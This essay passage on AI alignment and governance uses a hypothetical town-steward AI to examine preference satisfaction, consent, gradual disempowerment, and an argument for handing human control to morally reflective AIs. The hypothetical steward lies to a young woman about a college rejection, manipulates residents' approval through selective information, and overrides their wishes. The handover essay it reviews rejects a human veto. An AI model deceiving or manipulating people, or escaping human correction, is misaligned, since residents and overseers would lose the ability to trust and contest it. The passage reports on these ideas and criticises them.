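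Nobody has tested Jimmy's chatbot, and questions can also steer people. A steward trying to get the driver to give up his friends could ask him to recall his five worst evenings with them. Perry accepts that the chatbot's trainers would significantly influence it. But Jimmy can at least disagree with a question, which leaves him more choice than the woman next door, who can't place her bet.

### Standards for the job

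Most AI training aims to satisfy people's preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people construct their preferences from their values, reasons and social norms, and that these preferences are only evidence of what matters to them. Satisfying the preferences someone would have if better informed corrects for factual mistakes, as when a driver bets because he misunderstands the odds. But if his values change, for instance because he comes to love risk, this approach gives no reason to favor his old or new preferences, since neither set is better informed.

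Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each AI system with standards suited to its role. They point out that developers already do something like this. The people who rate a chatbot's answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful or truthful, which is different from reporting what they would personally enjoy. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant, which has several parts:

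- It doesn't assume that it knows what someone wants, or that a preference in one part of life carries over to another.
- When a choice is hard and the options are difficult to compare, it helps the person decide and doesn't pretend to know which is best.
- It respects the person's values, which can take priority over an immediate request, and lets them change without manipulating them.
- It refuses to help one person harm another.

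By this standard, the lie about the college is wrong however the young woman's life turns out, because a good adviser doesn't invent a rejection. We can judge the lie without estimating how lonely she would have been.

But the town's steward is also a doctor, landlord, lender and employment agent, as well as an assistant, and the standards for these jobs conflict. A doctor should encourage a patient to talk about his drinking, while a lender would want to know about it before approving a loan. Human institutions deal with this partly by giving the jobs to different people who don't share files. No profession has ever combined all these jobs, so somebody would have to write the steward's standards from scratch.

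Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate these standards. They prefer this to adding up preferences, which can sacrifice a minority. Suppose locking the doors of the town's 3,000 oldest residents at dusk would lower their satisfaction by 0.5 points each, but raise everyone else's by 0.1 because they would worry less about their parents. The total change is

$$17{,}000\times0.1-3{,}000\times0.5=+200$$

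so a steward that maximised the total would lock the doors. On the contractualist view that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour, the steward must be able to justify its rules to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. The man of 75 who walks by the river can reasonably reject this one, because he would lose his evenings so that other people could feel slightly calmer.

Much depends on what counts as reasonable, and people may never agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give three replies. The first, which is a good one, is that agreeing on rules is easier than agreeing on how to rank every possible outcome, which adding up preferences would require. The second is that people who disagree can often use separate AI systems, but this doesn't help when they share a single bus network or housing list. The third is that where the rules have gaps, an AI could follow the norms people would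 have agreed to if they had negotiated. This is risky if the steward works out the hypothetical agreement itself, because residents would then be bound by terms they never negotiated.

### Recording reasons as well as choices

Edelman and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, agree that preferences leave out too much. When a woman puts her career ahead of her relationships, her choice looks the same whether she is ambitious or her family is pressuring her. Economists have tried to correct for this by discarding choices made under conditions such as addiction, but they need some prior idea of a healthy choice to decide which ones to discard.

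Writing values down in ordinary language only partly specifies what an AI should do. If an AI is told to "be helpful" and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam, it could supply them, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the concepts without giving the answers. Each is helpful in some sense, so the instruction doesn't determine which one the AI should choose.

Edelman and colleagues want "thick models of value", which record why someone cares about a thing and how it relates to their other values. They compare such a model to a grammar, which limits how people form sentences without telling them what to say. Their main example is Moral Graph Elicitation, a two-stage method developed by Klingefjord and colleagues.

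A language model first interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to in choosing a good response. Someone who begins with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" might end up caring whether the girl can talk to trusted mentors with more experience of life. Participants then judge whether a person who moved from one value to another in that situation would become wiser. These judgements form a network, which an algorithm uses to find the values people tend to regard as wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 percent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

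This level of agreement is impressive on such a divisive subject, but the method reaches it partly by filtering out what it classes as ideology. A believer might reply that obedience to scripture *was* her value, and that the interviewer had replaced it with something more acceptable to people who don't share it. A grammar that excludes some statements does influence what people can say. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, and list as an open question how to distinguish an AI that helps people think about their values from one that subtly manipulates them.

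### Many authors

*Positive Alignment* puts more weight on who chooses. It holds that users and communities should decide which goals an AI pursues for them, including simply following instructions. It argues for spreading this power widely because knowledge of what makes a life good is local and scattered, so any central definition will fit many people badly. It even claims that a central attempt to define the good life "inevitably collapses into paternalism or authoritarianism". That is too strong as a general claim, since governments run schools and ban child labour without becoming tyrannies, but the danger is real. Chinese law, for example, requires generative AI to follow the "core socialist values" that the Communist Party sets.

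The alternative would be a market in values. A company would supply a capable general model, and other organisations would sell or give away layers that adjust how it behaves. Parents could buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity, and an online community could set its own rules for the AI agents that take part in it. Independent auditors would check whether each layer did what its developers promised. People who disliked some of a community's rules could leave with a copy and change those parts.

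Being able to leave is the important safeguard, and it works much better for software than for towns. A resident can change her chatbot in a minute, but moving to another town means giving up her flat, clinic and bus route. Children can't leave at all. If a girl's parents choose a package that never mentions other religions, they have used their freedom to restrict hers, and dividing power among many centres won't help her if the nearest one is restricting her. The paper leaves open when an AI may resist someone's stated wishes for the sake of their long-term flourishing, and who should be held responsible if the AI is wrong.

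### What the developers have written

In practice, AI companies decide. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, asks Claude to care about users' long-term well-being but describes paternalism and moralising as disrespectful. If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude should generally favour their autonomy. It should avoid encouraging reliance that isn't in a person's interest, and reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but someone who has said they want to improve needs a different kind of help. Claude should also be suspicious of any influence over people that it wouldn't be comfortable telling them about.

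That last test would catch the lie about the college, because the lie works only if the young woman never finds out. It is less useful against a long series of small recommendations, each of which the steward would readily disclose.

Under OpenAI's counterpart, the Model Spec, models should voice concerns when a request seems to conflict with a user's broader goals, but respect the user's final decision. An October 2025 revision added a section meant to discourage isolation and emotional reliance on the assistant. According to *Positive Alignment*, an update that December added instructions for the models to love humanity, be curious and be warm.

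Both companies' written policies fall between obedience and paternalism. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution, and Claude Sonnet 5 probably didn't when the simulated student pressed it into writing a whole essay.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also asked the public what rules their models should follow. With Anthropic, the Collective Intelligence Project recruited a representative sample of about 1,000 people to draft principles for a model. The model trained on these principles showed less social bias and did equally well on standard tests. OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world and changed some parts of the Model Spec that respondents disagreed with. It rejected some proposals, including one for customised political content, because it thought them too risky. These exercises gave people influence over the rules but no power to overrule either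 company.

### Can consent settle it?

If people agree to what an AI does to them, it is hard to call the result tyranny. But "agree" could mean that they consented beforehand, that they approved afterwards, or that they would approve if they thought it over, and the AI can influence each of these to a different extent.

| Type of consent | What the council asks | How the steward could produce it |
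|---|---|---|
| Prior consent | Did she agree before it happened? | By shaping her values or removing her alternatives before it asks |
| Later approval | Is she glad now? | By changing what she wants, or hiding what she lost |
| Approval on reflection | Would she approve if she considered it carefully? | By choosing the facts and arguments she considers |

Prior consent protects people best when they know what they are agreeing to, have a real alternative and can change their minds. The driver's request meets the first two conditions. To meet the third, he could arrange for the block to end 24 hours after he asks the steward to lift it. If he had an impulse to gamble at midnight on Tuesday, he would have to wait until midnight on Wednesday. By contrast, a resident has consented to very little if she must tick a box letting the steward "act for my well-being" before she can see a doctor,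 because the steward runs every clinic.

Consent can also go out of date, since someone who asked the steward at 20 to keep her focused on her career may want something else at 40. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss treating a person as a series of selves and adding up what each wants, but nobody knows how much weight a past self should have, and this approach ignores that the selves share one life. By the eighth year, a resident may still agree to a plan before the steward carries it out, but eight years of its recommendations may have shaped her agreement. Prior consent is a check on the steward only if the resident gave it before the steward influenced what she wants, and a child born in the steward's first year could not have consented before that influence began.

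Later approval is much easier to manufacture. Suppose the steward moves 100 elderly people into sheltered flats against their wishes, and 50 of them would eventually be glad. If it then sends all of them reports of burglaries in their old streets and stops mentioning the neighbours who ask after them, 90 end up glad. The flats are the same, and the steward had no better reason to move anyone.

A person may also later approve of either of two opposite decisions. The young woman is glad that she stayed near her sister. If she had gone to the city, she might have become an engineer who was glad that she left. Since she might have been glad of either choice, her approval can't show which one the steward should have made. Edelman and colleagues similarly argue that a chatbot user may be satisfied because the system learned what she wanted or because it manipulated her, and that there is no clear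 way to tell which. Claude's users gave unusually high ratings to conversations in which they had adopted false beliefs.

Still, people sometimes have good reason to thank those who overruled them. Many adults are grateful that someone made them learn to read. Learning to read also made them better able to object to compulsory schooling, because they can read its critics. The lie about the college made the woman less able to object, because it hid the fact she would have needed to complain.

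Approval on reflection, the standard Anthropic uses for reliance, seems safer because it asks for a person's considered judgement, but an adviser can still change that judgement without lying by choosing which facts to present. Suppose there are ten true facts in favour of a job abroad and ten against. The steward shows a resident two in favour and eight against, and after a week of careful thought she stays. If another adviser shows her eight in favour and two against, she reasons just as well and goes.

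The council could test her approval by giving her several independent advisers, each free to choose what to tell her. If they all lead her to the same conclusion, her approval deserves considerable weight, but if her conclusion changes with the adviser, it mostly reflects who spoke to her. The test would be expensive, so a steward would usually just predict what she would think on reflection, which gives her no chance to reach a conclusion the steward didn't expect. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that nobody has worked out which ways of changing someone's values are legitimate. Until someone does, approval on reflection can't be the only safeguard against a system that helps to shape those values.

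### Free people without power

People consent individually, but they can exercise some kinds of control only as a group. In the town's first year, 600 nurses, drivers and clerks ran its services. They could have closed the clinics in a day by going on strike, so the council had to listen to them. By the eighth year there are only 30, and a strike would cause little disruption. Residents can still vote and choose what to eat and whom to marry, but together they have lost much of their ability to make the town's institutions do what they want.

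In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could happen to whole societies without any AI seizing power. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, leaders have less reason to keep people content, and when people lose influence over one institution, their influence over others weakens too. For example, companies that no longer need many workers can use their profits to influence the state, and a state that no longer depends on taxing wages has less reason to resist. Competition makes the process hard to stop, because any company or country that keeps people in charge may fall behind.

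Edelman and colleagues have the same worry and, like Chan and colleagues in their review of life without work, compare the situation to that of states that live on oil revenue and can therefore neglect their citizens. The comparison isn't conclusive, since Norway grew rich from oil and remained a democracy, probably because it already had strong institutions. Norway's case suggests that a society's fate depends partly on how well it can govern itself when the money starts to come from somewhere else, so a town where nobody has stood for the council in years would be poorly prepared.

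Edelman and colleagues suggest intermediaries that bargain with AI companies on behalf of thousands of customers at once. A company would earn more if its users' lives went better by their own standards, and less if it merely kept them subscribed. This would give companies a reason to help people whose labour they no longer needed. It would also require a measure of how well lives are going that the companies couldn't game, and the steward's town is still looking for one.

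Speed causes a separate problem. Edelman and colleagues imagine a company whose AI obtains permits for a large project and displaces many people before they can respond. They suggest that AI representatives, trained on what citizens value, could negotiate on the citizens' behalf in real time, which might stop the project. But if the negotiations are too fast for people to follow, citizens depend on one AI to protect them from another. The paper leaves open how such a system would remain democratic.

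Losing collective control might not matter much as long as whoever takes control stays benevolent. One reader of a newsletter from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, pointed out that most people have almost no political power now, and that they could live freer lives than today's even under a benevolent emperor. People may be equally satisfied with a good emperor and a good parliament, and the difference appears only when they want to remove their government, which an emperor need not allow.

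### The case for handing over

The reader was replying to *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), an essay that the blogger Bentham's Bulldog wrote as a visiting scholar at Forethought. Bentham's Bulldog thinks people should eventually lose control of most important decisions, provided the right kind of AI gains it.

Part of the argument is that AI could make better decisions than people. People didn't evolve to be good, but developers can try to build AI systems with as much compassion and honesty as they like. Such systems could also become far more intelligent than people and act quickly enough to manage very fast technological change.

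Bentham's Bulldog wants AI systems to reflect on morality and revise their values, and opposes locking in the views of the 21st century. The argument is that nearly every past society accepted something that now looks monstrous, such as slavery or torture, so it would be suspicious if ours were the first to get everything right. Better advice might not be enough to correct our moral errors, because people often ignore moral conclusions they find inconvenient. For example, many who decide that eating meat is wrong go on eating it.

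The stakes are high because the distant future might contain vast numbers of digital minds, conscious beings that run on computers. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future built on a fair compromise between moral theories would have less than a tenth of the value of the best future. If people stay in charge, Bentham's Bulldog expects that nobody will steer the future by moral reasoning, and guesses that such a future would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise. Together these guesses imply that human control would lose more than 99 percent of the possible value. They matter most to someone who thinks that creating more happy beings makes the world much better, which many philosophers deny.

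Under the proposal, people should hand over control only once they have strong evidence that the AI systems aren't secretly scheming, reason well about philosophy, hold stable values that change only for good reasons, and have already managed smaller things such as companies. The process should ideally be reversible. People could also keep control of the solar system while AI decided what to do with the rest of the universe. This would answer many of the objections about personal freedom, though local institutions such as town councils are probably more concerned with what happens within the solar system.

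An essay by Bentham's Bulldog finds it plausible that democracy is valuable because it produces good decisions, in which case a system that produced much better ones would have a stronger claim to decide. The essay also rejects a human veto, comparing it to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen.

### Skill and authority

The chess comparison works because Carlsen and the beginner who would veto his moves both want him to win. The residents and the steward, however, may agree on how to reach an outcome but disagree on whether it is desirable. A man can accept that his doctor knows exactly how long a treatment would extend his life and still refuse the treatment.

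The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that knowing more than other people by itself gives someone the right to rule them. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, applies this and other theories of authority to a superintelligent AI with a limited role in government. Joseph Raz's theory could allow the AI some authority, because Raz held that an authority is legitimate when obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. People don't have to understand the authority's reasoning as long as they can judge its record.

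Raz's view would support some of what the steward does. Residents can sensibly let it write the bus timetable because they can see whether the buses run on time, but it has no record for them to judge on how the town should live in fifty years. Rost expects this difficulty to grow with the gap in ability between people and AI. Parliaments can delegate interest rates to a central bank because they can monitor the bank and take the power back. A superintelligent AI could reverse this relationship, since it would understand its supervisors much better than they understood it.

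Philip Pettit's theory of freedom is less favourable, since it holds that people are unfree whenever someone has uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even if that power is never used. A kind steward that could lock any door in town would still dominate the residents unless they could effectively challenge it. Bentham's Bulldog could reply that most of the universe's future inhabitants might be digital, and that humans would dominate them under human rule. If such minds exist and can suffer, that is a reason to protect them and perhaps to give them a vote, but not obviously a reason for people to give up every means of challenging the system that governs them.

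Rost finds that the AI's role would fail four of six tests of acceptable government. Better institutions might fix two of these failures by limiting the AI's powers and ensuring that society could cope if the AI broke down. Rost thinks the other two need new political theory, because citizens couldn't follow the AI's reasons and would be permanently too weak to contest its decisions. The tests are demanding, and existing central banks and courts don't fully pass them either. They also concern an AI far beyond human understanding, so they apply less strongly to a steward whose decisions a good auditor can still follow.

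Other critics doubt that anyone could meet the essay's conditions. A chess program's skill can be measured by its wins, but there is no agreed list of correct moral answers to check an AI against. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking philosophers whether the AI reasons better than the best of them, which would test its skill at argument more than the truth of its conclusions. One of Forethought's readers found it unclear why an AI aligned with human values would adopt a morality that contradicts them, or in what sense it would still be aligned if it did.

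Another reader raised what may be the most practical objection, that whoever controls an AI system can rewrite its values, which nobody can do to a parliament full of people. If a single system ran every institution, anyone who gained access to it would control them all. Bentham's Bulldog replied that the proposal covers only wise and virtuous AI, but the reader pointed out that being virtuous doesn't protect an AI from having its values edited. The essay's suggestion to require agreement among several companies' systems would help, as long as nobody could gain access to all of them.

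AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) attacks the proposal as undemocratic. The commentary argues that people who want to maximise total well-being have too much influence at AI companies, and that some might risk human extinction for the sake of blissful machines. To show how common such views are, it relies mainly on one researcher's estimate that about 10 percent of AI professionals could accept extinction because AI would be morally superior. Bentham's Bulldog isn't arguing for extinction, and the proposal reserves a large share of resources for people. But the commentary is right that a small group shouldn't settle the question for everyone. Its own remedy, having the American government block utilitarian influence over AI, would let one government decide which moral views may shape the technology.

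A handover that people could reverse would answer several of these objections, and Bentham's Bulldog suggests a legal process for taking back control. But a legal process alone would not ensure that people could do so. If the town voted to dismiss its steward in the eighth year, the 30 remaining workers would have to run the clinics, the buses and the housing office the next morning.
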